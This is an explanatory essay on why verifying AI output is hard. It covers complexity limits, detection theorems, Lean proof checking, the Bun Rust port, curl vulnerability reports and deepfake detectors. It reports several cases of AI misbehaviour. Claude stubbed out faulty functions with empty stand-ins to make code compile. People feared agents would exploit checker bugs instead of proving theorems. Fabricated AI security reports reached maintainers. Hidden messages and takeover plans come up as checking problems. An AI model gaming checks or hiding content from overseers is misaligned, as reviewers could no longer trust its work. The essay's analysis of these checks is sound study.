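If a program halts, the number of steps it takes can serve as a certificate, because a checker can run the program for that many steps and see whether it halts. A claim that a program never halts covers every future step, so running it for a year doesn't show that it will keep running after that. No reliable proof system can certify every program that runs forever. If one could, a computer could run any program while searching for a proof that it never halts. Eventually either the program would halt or the search would find a proof, which would solve the halting problem.

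A claim that a program is secure also covers every possible input. One crashing file proves that an image reader has a flaw, but proving that it has none means showing that no possible file exposes one, and there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ files of 1,000 bytes alone. Testing random files may miss the flaw. If the crash happens only when a file starts with eight particular bytes, a checker testing a billion random files a second would need nearly 600 years on average to find such a file.

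A yes-or-no problem is in the class coNP if every "no" has a short certificate that a polynomial-time program can check. The class NP is defined the same way for "yes" answers. The question "Does this program get through every file of up to n bits without crashing in its first n² steps?" is in coNP, because one crashing file certifies a "no". Most theorists believe that NP and coNP differ. If they do, then for some programs a correct "yes" has no short certificate, whatever kind of certificate the checker accepts.

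Some claims that something doesn't exist are easy to check, because the structure of the problem allows a short certificate. Prime numbers have short certificates, even though "x is prime" means that no smaller number above 1 divides x. The loop of five clashing exams also proved that no two-session timetable exists.

One commenter on Wentworth's post applied these classes to AI plans. Checking that a plan contains no hidden message is closer to coNP than to NP, because seeing the plan doesn't make it easy to confirm that no message is there. Checking whether a series of actions is the first half of a strategy to take over the world may be closer to PSPACE, the class that includes perfect play in many board games. These are analogies, since nobody has stated either question precisely.

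A computer could in principle settle any coNP question by trying every case, but some questions about programs with no limit on their running time can't be settled at all. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no method can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, a checker that could always tell whether a program will ever e-mail the user's pictures to a stranger could also solve the halting problem. To find out whether a program that can't send e-mail halts, we could add a line at the end that sends the pictures to a stranger, then run the checker on the new program. The new program sends the pictures exactly when the original halts.

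Help from the producer doesn't remove the limit entirely. Programmers often annotate code with assertions, such as "the width is never zero at this line". In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato prove a version of Rice's theorem both for finding correct assertions and for checking ones that somebody else supplies. They also prove that finding assertions is, in a precise sense, harder than checking them.

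Rice's theorem applies to methods that must work on every program, so it doesn't stop anyone from proving that a particular program is safe. Alfonseca and colleagues nevertheless used an argument of this kind to claim that nobody could contain a superintelligent AI. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, disputes that the theorem rules out verifying AI systems, and this objection seems right.

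Real computers also have finite memory. A program with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states, so if it takes no further input or random bits, it must halt or start repeating itself within 2ᵐ steps. This makes the halting problem solvable in principle, but 300 bits already allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe, so running a program for that many steps is impractical.

### Which replies to Wentworth succeed

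The commenter who argued longest with Wentworth said that a checker can send back any unclear case. Suppose you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and get one that measures 6.0000001 inches. You can ask for a taller pile instead of finding a better ruler. Similarly, if you ask for a program that halts and get one that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic, you can ask for a different one.

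A checker that follows this policy tolerates many false alarms to keep misses rare. For example, it might reject every program with a loop unless the loop runs a fixed number of times. Every program it accepts will halt, but it will reject many others that would have halted. Many websites similarly don't let visitors post raw HTML, the code that web pages are written in, because harmless HTML is hard to tell from harmful HTML. They accept a simpler format instead, which still lets visitors write most of what they want.

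This reply works against the halting example, because a producer who wants to cooperate can easily write a program that clearly halts. It works less well where no clear version exists. A customer who insists on a short resolution proof for a large colouring will reject every valid colouring, since the theorem applies to all of them.

Wentworth answered that an adversary would look for cases that seem clear but aren't. A checker can only send back work it recognises as doubtful. The commenter replied that somebody else could point out the trick, and that flaws are usually easy to confirm once pointed out. He had looked at results from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly with an explanation.

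Wentworth wasn't convinced. He argued that people would mostly fail to notice flaws they couldn't confirm even after hearing the explanation, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that such flaws don't exist. The commenter suggested looking for flaws that take an hour to confirm, then ten hours, then a hundred. He added that in software, someone who claims to have found a security hole can prove it by carrying out the attack. This is a good answer for holes that an attack exposes at once, but a weaker one for damage that takes years to appear or that a system causes only after release.

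A flaw that is easy to confirm still has to be found. The commenter acknowledged that an attacker can put all its effort into hiding a flaw in one place, while the defender has to search everywhere. He plans to have AI systems do the searching, and how much reassurance that provides depends on how often they succeed. Suppose one program in five has a security hole, and a reviewing model finds the hole 90% of the time. If the model reports nothing, the chance of a hole drops from 20% to about 2.4%. If the producer hides holes so well that the model finds only 10% of them, the chance drops only to about 18%.

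The two also disagreed about how reliable a checker needs to be. The commenter said that catching fraud takes a tiny fraction of the effort of committing it, and that a meaningful chance of catching it is enough to make delegation work. Wentworth replied that reviewing papers is easy only because reviewers don't have to catch everything, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing an error carried the death penalty. The commenter answered that nobody would feel competent to write papers either. The commenter has a point about ordinary work, where a penalty can deter fraud and people can correct mistakes later, but a meaningful chance of detection is much less reassuring if one miss would be a catastrophe.

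Some of Wentworth's doubts don't depend on any theorem. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he traces many of his disagreements with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to how easy checking is. Leike's shoppers can compare smartphones they couldn't build, but Wentworth thinks most of the goods in his house are worse than they should be, in ways he would pay to fix if he knew what to look for. The comments on that essay discuss how to choose the fridge that best serves your long-term values. Even a formal proof that one fridge is best wouldn't settle the choice, because you couldn't tell whether the proof makes the right assumptions about your values. Another participant objected that this isn't a hard computational problem, because nobody has stated it as a computational problem. On that view, which seems correct, the shopper lacks a specification, and more computing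 power wouldn't supply one.

### Generated bits that pass for random ones

Some cryptographic programs produce outputs that efficient checkers supposedly can't recognise. One example is a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a much longer string of bits, say from 256 bits to a million. The same seed always gives the same string.

A distinguisher is a checker that tries to tell these strings from truly random ones. Its advantage is the difference between how often it labels each kind "generated":

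advantage = |P("generated", given a generated string) − P("generated", given a random string)|

A distinguisher that guesses has an advantage of 0, and a perfect one has an advantage of 1. For example, a bad generator might take three random bits and add a fourth to make the number of 1s even. A distinguisher that labels any string with an even number of 1s "generated" will apply that label to every generated string and half of the random ones, so its advantage is 0.5.

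A generator is secure if, as the seed gets longer, the advantage of every polynomial-time distinguisher shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of the seed's length. The generated and random strings are then computationally indistinguishable. A proof that secure generators exist would prove P ≠ NP, because if P = NP, a checker could tell quickly whether any seed produces a given string. Cryptographers rely on generators that have withstood attempts to break them.

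A generated string still contains the information needed to recognise it. At most 2²⁵⁶ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible strings come from the generator, so a checker with unlimited time could try every seed and would almost never be wrong. A checker given the seed only has to run the generator once and compare the results, so the seed is a certificate that the string came from the generator. A random string has no matching certificate, because the claim that no seed produces it is about all 2²⁵⁶ seeds.

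This explains Leike's example of the encrypted dog picture. Encryption flips each bit of the picture where the generated string has a 1. The result looks like random bits to anyone without the seed, which is used to regenerate the string, flip the same bits back and see the dog. A checker that could tell such files from random ones could also break the generator.

Nobody designs image or text models to meet this strict standard, so these results don't show that deepfake detectors must fail. But the same kind of barrier can affect screening AI outputs for harm. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient filter outside a model can tell some harmful outputs from safe ones.

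### Signatures that are easy to check and hard to forge

With digital signatures, the secret helps the checker. The signer creates a secret key for signing and a public key that anyone can use for checking. A toy version of RSA has the public key (55, 3). The signer first reduces the message to a short number, its fingerprint, which here is 7. The signature is the number below 55 whose cube leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 55.

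That number is 28. The checker computes 28³ = 21,952, which is 399 × 55 + 7, and accepts. A signer who knows that 55 = 5 × 11 can calculate the signature directly from the two primes. Here a forger could try every number up to 54, but real keys replace 55 with a number of 600 digits or more. Security then depends on the assumption that nobody can find the signature in a reasonable time without the secret key. Factoring the large number would reveal that key, but Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, calls factoring the product of two 1,000-digit primes practically impossible.

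Cryptographers expect a signature scheme to leave a forger only a negligible chance of producing a valid signature for a new message, even if the forger can get the signer to sign any other messages they choose. So checking a signature takes little computation even against an adversary, unlike searching for hidden flaws. But the signature confirms only that somebody used the secret key on that exact message. The message could be false, or the key could have been stolen. The same method works for photographs and videos if the camera or publisher signs the file.

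### How much evidence the content contains

A detector without a key has to rely on differences between fake and genuine items. If those differences are small, unlimited computing power won't help. The total variation distance, or TV, measures how large they are. Let M be the distribution of machine-written texts and H the distribution of human-written ones. For any test E that a text can pass or fail, compare the probability of passing under each distribution. TV is the largest gap that any test can achieve:

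TV(M, H) = max over E of |P_M(E) − P_H(E)|

Suppose 30% of machine texts and 20% of human texts contain a semicolon, and the texts are otherwise alike. Then the total variation distance (TV) between them is 0.1. In the language of pseudorandom generators, TV is the best advantage a distinguisher with unlimited computing power could have.

Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, prove that every detector satisfies

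AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

To derive this, plot the share of machine texts that a detector catches against its false alarm rate x as the cut-off moves. The area under this curve is the AUC. Flagging a text is itself a test, so the share caught can't exceed x + TV, and it can't exceed 1 either. The largest possible area is therefore the area under the line x + TV from 0 to 1 − TV, plus a strip of height 1 and width TV:

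(1 − TV)²/2 + TV(1 − TV) + TV = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

The same reasoning limits how many fakes a detector can catch at a particular false alarm rate.

| TV | Highest possible AUC | Most fakes caught at a 1% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

These are upper limits, and a real detector may do much worse. The theorem holds for any two distributions, so it applies to images and voices as well as text. It doesn't give the value of TV, which depends on whose work the detector is comparing. Sadasivan and colleagues mention that an adversary could train a model to mimic a particular group's writing, which could bring TV close to 0 for that group.

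Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) reply in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a detector may have more than one sample to work with. Given n independent texts from the same source, the relevant TV is the distance between the distributions of n-text collections, which approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. The ceiling on AUC rises with it, so enough samples allow reliable detection as long as the distributions of human and AI text differ at all.

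Suppose an account's posts are either all written by humans or all written by machines, and that a certain phrase appears in 55% of machine posts and 45% of human posts. If the posts are independent and otherwise alike, a detector only needs to count how many contain the phrase.

| Posts from the account | TV | Highest possible AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.595 |
| 25 | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
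| 500 | 0.98 | above 0.999 |

Chakraborty and colleagues are right that the first theorem doesn't make detection impossible, but under their own result it can still require many posts. The number needed grows roughly as one over the square of the difference between the human and AI distributions, so if a producer shrinks that difference from ten percentage points to five, the detector needs four times as many posts. The best possible detector also compares how probable the texts are under each distribution, and nobody knows those probabilities exactly for human writing.

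A long text can replace many short ones, but its sentences aren't independent. If they mostly repeat the same clues, extra length adds little. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey that covers both theorems, notes that the possibility result extends to samples that aren't independent. Someone judging a single photograph or a two-line message may have no other samples, and an account that mixes one fake with 99 genuine posts doesn't provide 100 samples from the same source.

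Extra samples also don't help much against a secure pseudorandom generator. The total variation distance between the generator's output and truly random strings is already almost 1 for a single million-bit string, so the maximum AUC is almost 1 too. But an efficient checker without the seeds still does little better than guessing, even after seeing thousands of strings.

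## Proofs and software: what checking has cost in practice

Proofs written for a computer have the most exact specifications of any AI output. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's model Claude and published it as 17 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean. Reading it at one line per second without stopping would take more than six months.

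### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

The statement itself takes up one line. It is about the zeta function, which turns one complex number into another. If the function equals 0 at some number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. (The exception for 1 is a technicality. The function has no proper value there, but Lean requires it to have one.)

Sutherland (2026) posted the first results the same day in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 modules, the files that make up the proof, compiled without errors. A checker called nanoda accepted the whole proof in 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80 threads (streams of work that a computer runs in parallel), and another called con-leche took 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64. The two checks used about 37 and 3.5 thread-hours, which would cost about $1.85 and 17 cents at five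 cents per thread-hour, roughly what cloud companies charge. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, an agent from the company whose model had helped find the proof, but anyone with a big enough computer can repeat them from the files he posted.

Both checkers are kernels, fairly small programs that go through a finished proof and confirm that each step follows the rules. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, gave an example in a talk in March 2026. A number n is odd if some whole number k satisfies n = 2k + 1. To prove that 3 is odd, you supply k = 1, and the kernel calculates that 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. If you supply k = 2, it gets 5 and rejects the proof.

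Long proofs work the same way, with each step applying a rule of logic or a theorem that the kernel has already accepted. People seldom write every step themselves; they or an AI model write commands that generate the steps. Whether the kernel accepts a step doesn't depend on where it came from or how many attempts it took. Checking each step this strictly also exposes gaps that human readers skip over. The mathematician Terence Tao found a mistake in one of his papers because Lean would not accept that n − 3 is greater than 0. He had established only that n is greater than 2, and the difference is 0 when n = 3. He added a footnote about the mistake to the published paper.

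After a kernel accepts a proof, someone must still check that it proves the right statement. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof the day after its release, using four criteria from *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Xena's blog post on how to read such claims. First, the formal statement must match the conjecture, and experts had already vetted the version in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Second, the code must compile, and dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported file. Third, the code must prove the right statement, so volunteers wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's version, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical to it. Fourth, the proof must be valid. Lean's official kernel and several others accepted the export, which is plain data, so malicious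 code in the original could not interfere.

The thread-hours don't include these people's work. Somebody also had to look into every odd result. For example, five of the modules hit the default step limit of a checker called lean4lean and passed after a rerun with a higher limit. The version of con-leche that came with Lean declined the proof because it didn't support one kind of definition in it, and a newer version accepted it. A person had to establish that neither result was a rejection. Neither Sutherland nor the two communities give a total for the hours people spent.

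### Work that others had already done

The check needed so little computing partly because other people had spent years building the definitions it relies on. Alpöge's code proves the Riemann hypothesis and four other headline theorems. A file that only states these theorems still contains 51,692 declarations, because every definition builds on earlier ones, which Mathlib supplied.

Mathlib, which dates from 2017, has 2.5 million lines, nearly 300,000 theorems, over 100,000 definitions and more than 700 contributors, according to Hales (2026) in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. This library only has to be built once, and every later proof can use it. If each new theorem had needed its own library, the human work of vetting the definitions would have far exceeded the work of running a kernel.

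Writing formal proofs also used to take a great deal of work. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and has about 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days. Line counts exaggerate the difference, since AI systems write long proofs. People cut another AI-written proof, about packing spheres in 24 dimensions, from about 500,000 lines to 200,000.

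The memory needed to run all those lines through a checker already limits who can check them. Anthropic asked the mathematician who wrote the Xena post to look at the Fermat proof, and his computer quickly ran out of memory. He wouldn't vouch for anything until he had seen the code compile, so the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The fastest check of the Riemann proof needs about 50 gigabytes, more than most laptops have.

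Some projects are already much larger. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, mentions one with over 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of more than a billion. He writes that the current way of running outside checkers doesn't scale to that size. His team is working on incremental checking, which would avoid rechecking everything when a few files change.

### Bugs in the checkers

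Kernels are programs, so they can have bugs. The serious kind is a soundness bug, which could make the kernel accept a proof of something false (a miss, in the terms used here). People had found very few in Lean over the years. In 2026, AI models became good at finding all sorts of bugs, and for a short time they found a number of them in Lean's kernel, other Lean checkers and other proof assistants.

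This was worrying because AI systems were also writing more of the proofs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes the fear that an agent might look for a bug in the checker instead of a proof. Breitner, who works on Lean, had not seen any agent try this without being asked.

The usual protection is to run several kernels written by different programmers, ideally in different languages, so that they are unlikely to have the same bug. But the programmers can still misunderstand Lean's logic in the same way, or the logic itself might have a flaw.

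In response, Claude wrote con-leche and proved it consistent, under heavy supervision by Breitner. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so we can read all of it as true claims about sets. A contradiction can't be read that way, so con-leche can't accept a proof of one.

That guarantee assumes that set theory is consistent, which mathematicians generally take for granted. It also assumes that Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche correctly. The compiler that turns con-leche into machine code could also introduce an error, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, and then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. A compiler bug that affects one is very unlikely to affect the other.

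None of this makes checking slower. Con-leche executes 0.69 times as many instructions as the official kernel on Mathlib, and checks the whole library in about 100 seconds on eight threads. The effort went into building it. Breitner first spent several weeks on a checker that justified every step as it ran, then abandoned it because it was too slow. Con-leche was ready to check the Riemann proof when it appeared that November.

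### Whether the code states the theorem

No kernel can tell whether a formal statement means what the paper claims, so somebody still has to read it.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an AI model, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for around 38 of those (13%) doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper, for example, proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. Its accompanying code proves Corollary 5.4, which is impressive but isn't the main result. A reader who saw "checked in Lean" next to the title could easily believe that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture.

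Some misstatements are easy to spot. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns whole numbers greater than 0, and the Xena post gives a plausible-looking version that leaves out "greater than 0". That version is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Anyone competent in Lean would notice this within two lines of code, and no proof of it would compile. A misstatement that weakens a theorem is more dangerous, because the weaker theorem may well have a proof.

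Other statements take far longer to read. A statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, needed over 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 crucial lines of definitions in a library written by AI, and the Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's code proves the theorem, because the theorem would probably be false if the list of groups were wrong. This is decent evidence, but some errors in the definitions could remain.

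The human effort of checking therefore depends on how many unvetted definitions the statement uses, and hardly at all on the length of the proof. The Riemann hypothesis took little effort because Mathlib already had a one-line version that anyone could inspect. But the Riemann proof is a poor guide to how much attention an ordinary AI-written proof gets, because the problem is famous. Dozens of people set to work on it within a day, whereas more than a month after OpenAI's release, nobody had systematically applied the four criteria to its papers. The Xena post reports no reason to expect failures in those papers.

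### Programs with proofs

Programmers can use the same kernels to check software. In early 2026, a general-purpose AI model translated zlib, a widely used data compression library, from C into Lean. The new version, lean-zip, passed the test suite, and the model then proved that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. The theorem de Moura presented in March covers every compression level and any data smaller than one gibibyte, about a billion bytes. In the version Lean (2026) presented in June, the user sets a limit on output size, and the theorem covers all data up to that limit.

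No amount of testing could cover so many files. But this theorem doesn't require the compressed file to be any smaller, so a "compressor" and "decompressor" that both return their input unchanged would satisfy it too. The theorem also doesn't cover damaged files or files compressed by another program. Those requirements need separate theorems or tests.

The programmer who writes the blog kirancodes.me had a Claude agent look for faults in lean-zip over a weekend, mostly by fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs. In over 105 million runs, the agent found no memory faults in the verified code. It found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs rely on, which affected every version of Lean up to then. It also found an input that could stop lean-zip's archive reader from working. Nobody had verified the archive reader.

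Proving properties of software can take little work when the specification is clear. Amazon's Cedar is a language for rules about who may access what, and its developers proved a key property of its rule checker in 18 person-days. Most software lacks such a clear specification. *The Specification Spectrum* points out that before a whole system can be proved correct, someone must write a complete and faultless formal account of what it should do. It says that projects verified with Lean are mostly tens of thousands of lines long and take a lot of manual work, even with help from language models. De Moura expects AI to write the code and the proofs and even to draft specifications, but says that reading a specification and confirming that it is what you meant "remains the human job".

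An old program can sometimes save people this work by serving as the specification. De Moura wrote a three-line function that applies an operation to every item in a tree of data, then asked an AI model for an optimised version and a proof that the two always give the same result. The model produced 70 lines of code and proof without supervision, and De Moura only had to understand his own three lines.

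Large AI-written programs usually come without any proof of correctness. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (De Moura, 2026) discusses a C compiler that Anthropic built with parallel AI agents in two weeks, for under $20,000. The compiler has 100,000 lines and can compile big programs such as the PostgreSQL database. In February nobody was formally verifying it, so its developers had to rely on testing.

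### Bun's million assertions

Bun is a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move its 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rules out many memory errors. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. With one engineer supervising Claude, the port took 11 days in May 2026 and cost around $165,000 at list prices. Anthropic had bought Bun the previous December, so Sumner was writing about his employer's model.

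For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the Rust version, at least two others looked for errors in it, and another applied the fixes. Up to 64 copies worked at once. The resulting change added over a million lines. At 300 lines an hour, a person would need more than 3,000 hours to review it. Sumner read a lot of the code alongside the original and checked that the AI reviewers were catching discrepancies, but he couldn't have read it all in 11 days.

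He relied mainly on Bun's tests. They were written in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, so they ran on the new version just as they had on the old one. On Linux there were 60,624 tests containing 1,386,826 assertions, each comparing an actual result with the expected one. Writing them was another piece of one-time work that had already been done. Someone doing the same port on a project with few tests couldn't have been nearly as confident in the result.

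Even good tests need some supervision. When Sumner told Claude to get the code to compile, Claude replaced faulty functions with empty stand-ins. Sumner added a rule for the reviewers to reject such workarounds. Before merging the port, he also checked by hand that the tests were running and not being skipped.

The port passed the whole test suite on every platform but still broke things that had worked before. By July, Sumner knew of 19 such regressions, and his team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looked the same in Zig and Rust but behaved differently. For example, one line of the Zig version added a file to a list while checking a condition. In Rust, the equivalent check runs in the debug builds that developers use but is left out of the release builds that users get, so in those builds the file was never added.

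In another case, the code still had a placeholder value of 64 where the original used 2,048. This cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceed the new limit. A smaller mistake made Bun show a package called oxfmt as "oxfmtr". None of these bugs would be hard to test for, but somebody would have had to think of testing for them. The old program was in effect a complete specification, and a million assertions tested only part of its behavior.

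Checking went on long after the 11 days. The team did 11 rounds of AI security review. Fuzzing ran Bun's parsers 100 billion times and led to around 15 fixes. Anthropic began shipping the port in Claude Code on 17 June. The programmer Simon Willison reported in *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now* (2026) that his own copy contained the names of 563 Rust files. Sumner says barely anyone noticed the change.

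*Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced the first stable release on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. That was about nine times as long as the port took, but not all of it was spent on checking, because the release also included new features and fixes for over 2,900 issues.

Meanwhile, unreviewed work piled up. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, counted 1,277 open pull requests (proposed changes waiting to be accepted) from Bun's AI agent on 9 July and 2,475 on 27 July, a net increase of about 67 a day. In August, Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, put the total from all contributors at over 5,000. Both writers are critics of the project, and their counts don't show how many of the changes were good, but they do suggest that Claude was producing changes faster than the team could decide on them.

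The $165,000 doesn't show whether checking the port cost less than writing it, because it covers both the writing and the AI reviewers. It also leaves out Sumner's time and, as Lockwood points out, apparently the servers that ran the tests.

### Vulnerability reports to curl

A security report claims that a program has a vulnerability, and the maintainers have to decide whether it does without even a test suite to go by. The best-documented case is curl, a tool for transferring data over the internet with many billions of installations. In September 2025, its team of seven experienced maintainers was getting three or four reports a week. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl, wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) that assessing a report took anything from hours to several days and usually involved several people, and that only a small fraction of reports turned out to be real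 vulnerabilities.

On 1 February 2026, curl stopped paying bounties for vulnerability reports, as Stenberg (2026) recounts in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*. By then, anyone could have an AI model write a report in moments, and the bounties gave people a reason to submit one. Many reports were fabricated, describing functions that didn't exist and crashes that had never happened, and the maintainers had to spend time on each before they could dismiss it. This is an example of Brandolini's law, which holds that refuting nonsense takes far more effort than producing it.

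Stenberg (2026) reports in *ignore the slop* that the fabrications have practically ceased since the spring. Removing the reward may have helped, but the models had also become much better at finding real bugs, so it's hard to say how much. The workload still went up. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, told his mailing list that about ten new reports came in every day for a while in October. That is about 20 times the rate of a year earlier. AI had played some part in all of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months.

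Better reports take longer to assess because nobody can reject them at a glance. Stenberg still put the time at "hours to days per issue" in October 2026, though this is a maintainer's estimate without timed records. If each report took four person-hours, ten a day would keep five people busy full-time.

Reports now often include a reproducer, a piece of code that triggers the problem. This is a kind of certificate that something goes wrong, but it doesn't show that the fault is a security hole. AI models often find strange combinations of options that make curl misbehave but that no real application is likely to use. To tell a vulnerability from an ordinary bug, a maintainer has to judge how people use the software, which no exact specification covers.

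In the autumn, the curl project signed up for a free scanning service from Anthropic, and on 5 November the service sent it 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg (2026) published the curl team's verdicts on them in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the reports in the batch, 91% described real bugs, but only 11% described real vulnerabilities. The second figure would have been higher if the team had not recently raised its standard for the mildest vulnerabilities. The completely wrong report proposed a fix that would have created the vulnerability it warned about, so accepting it without checking would have been worse than ignoring it. Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to write the fix. Two weeks after the batch arrived,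 11 of the bugs still had no fix.

Stenberg's October slides also cite figures from the vendor Contrast Security. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes each, reviewing them would take 1,780 hours and cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. The half hour per finding looks like a round figure for planning, and a vendor may have its own reasons for stressing it. But even at one minute per finding, the review would cost over $4,000.

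A scanner can also report nothing when flaws remain. On 24 August, Stenberg mentioned that two AI scanners, from Anthropic and OpenAI, had nothing more to report in curl. Within days, a system from the company AISLE found six flaws that received CVEs, entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) is the company's own advertisement for this result.

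The maintainers could not ignore the minor reports, because if curl refuses to list a genuine vulnerability, the reporter can appeal and another body will list it. Since 26 October, the project has therefore handled all but the most serious reports in public. Stenberg (2026) admits in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that this doesn't reduce the work per report and gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the flaws. He hopes outsiders will take on some of the assessment, as the main maintainers are all overloaded.

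### Whether maintainers would merge the code

People publish accounts like these when they have a reason to. Anthropic benefits from the story of Bun, and Stenberg was explaining why his team couldn't cope. A company that gives up on an AI rewrite after three months has little reason to publish what it spent, and a project that deals with its reports easily has no news to announce. Each side also tends to know only the time and money it spent itself. Stenberg can describe the work of assessing a report, but not the work of producing it. So we can't use these cases to work out how often checking takes less time or money than producing, or how much less on average.

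Studies that review a whole set of AI-written changes avoid some of this selection. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published one in March 2026 based on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects. Maintainers reviewed AI-written patches that had passed the benchmark's tests and would have rejected roughly half of them, so passing the tests was clearly a weaker standard than the one the maintainers applied. The patches came from models of 2024 and 2025, which had no chance to respond to comments as a human contributor would, so newer models in ordinary use may well do better.

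Curl's maintainers see the same gap in the changes people send them. The number of pull requests written partly with AI rose steeply in the autumn of 2026, and Stenberg found their quality uneven. He suspects that some contributors don't understand the code their agents wrote, so the reviewer is the first person to work out what it does. In October, curl cut the number of pull requests a contributor may have open at once to two, whether or not they use AI.

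## Benchmark tests of deepfake detectors

A deepfake is a picture, video or recording made or altered with AI to pass for real. The checker has nothing to compare a suspect file with, whereas a proof can be compared with its theorem and the port of Bun with the old program. Researchers therefore train detectors on examples and test them on benchmarks, which are collections of media already labelled as genuine or fake. Many detectors have scored almost perfectly on one benchmark and barely better than guessing on another.

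### What a detector learns

Training starts with thousands of faces labelled real or fake. For each face, a neural network outputs a number from 0 to 1, its estimate of the chance that the face is fake. The training program then adjusts the network slightly to move that estimate towards the correct label. Developers don't specify which clues to use, so the network comes to rely on whichever ones most easily separate the real faces from the fake ones. To judge a video, many detectors score a few dozen frames and average the results.

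The easiest clue in an older face swap is often a seam. The software generates a face and pastes it into a genuine frame, so the pasted area differs slightly from its surroundings in sharpness, colour or noise. Newer generators produce the whole frame, which leaves no seam. But most of them work on a compressed description of the picture, which a network called a decoder then turns into pixels. The decoder leaves faint patterns in the finest detail, which software can detect by separating the image into coarse and fine frequencies.

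In *TwinD*, Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2026) measured how well each kind of clue works across different types of fakes. They trained the same network on different sets of fakes and tested it on ten datasets of pasted-in faces and five of fully generated frames. One training set was FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of face manipulations that most detectors of face deepfakes are trained on. Another consisted of genuine frames passed through a decoder, so that they differed from the originals only in the patterns the decoder left.

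| Fakes used in training | AUC on pasted-in faces | AUC on fully generated frames |
|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ only | 0.966 | 0.709 |
| Decoded genuine frames only | 0.649 | 0.914 |
| Both, plus genuine frames with an artificial seam | 0.979 | 0.953 |

A detector that has learned to recognize only seams is much weaker on fakes without them, and one that has learned to recognize only decoder artifacts does badly on face swaps.

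Physical clues also go out of date. Early detectors looked for faces that seldom blinked, which worked until generators improved. DeepFakesON-Phys looks for the slight colour changes that a pulse causes in skin, and its developers reported an AUC of 0.999 on a set of face swaps. *PulseGuard* (2026) tested the released software on newer videos of talking faces and reports an AUC of 0.576. The low score was partly due to the program that finds the face in each frame, which cropped it badly when the head was turned.

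A detector can score well by using clues unrelated to forgery. If the genuine clips in a training set come from television and the fakes come straight from a generator, they may differ in compression, and the detector can learn to recognise that difference. *μFlow* (Pontorno, Litrico and colleagues, 2026) avoids depending on any generator's traces by training on genuine faces alone and treating unusual faces as fake, but such a detector still depends on which genuine faces it has seen.

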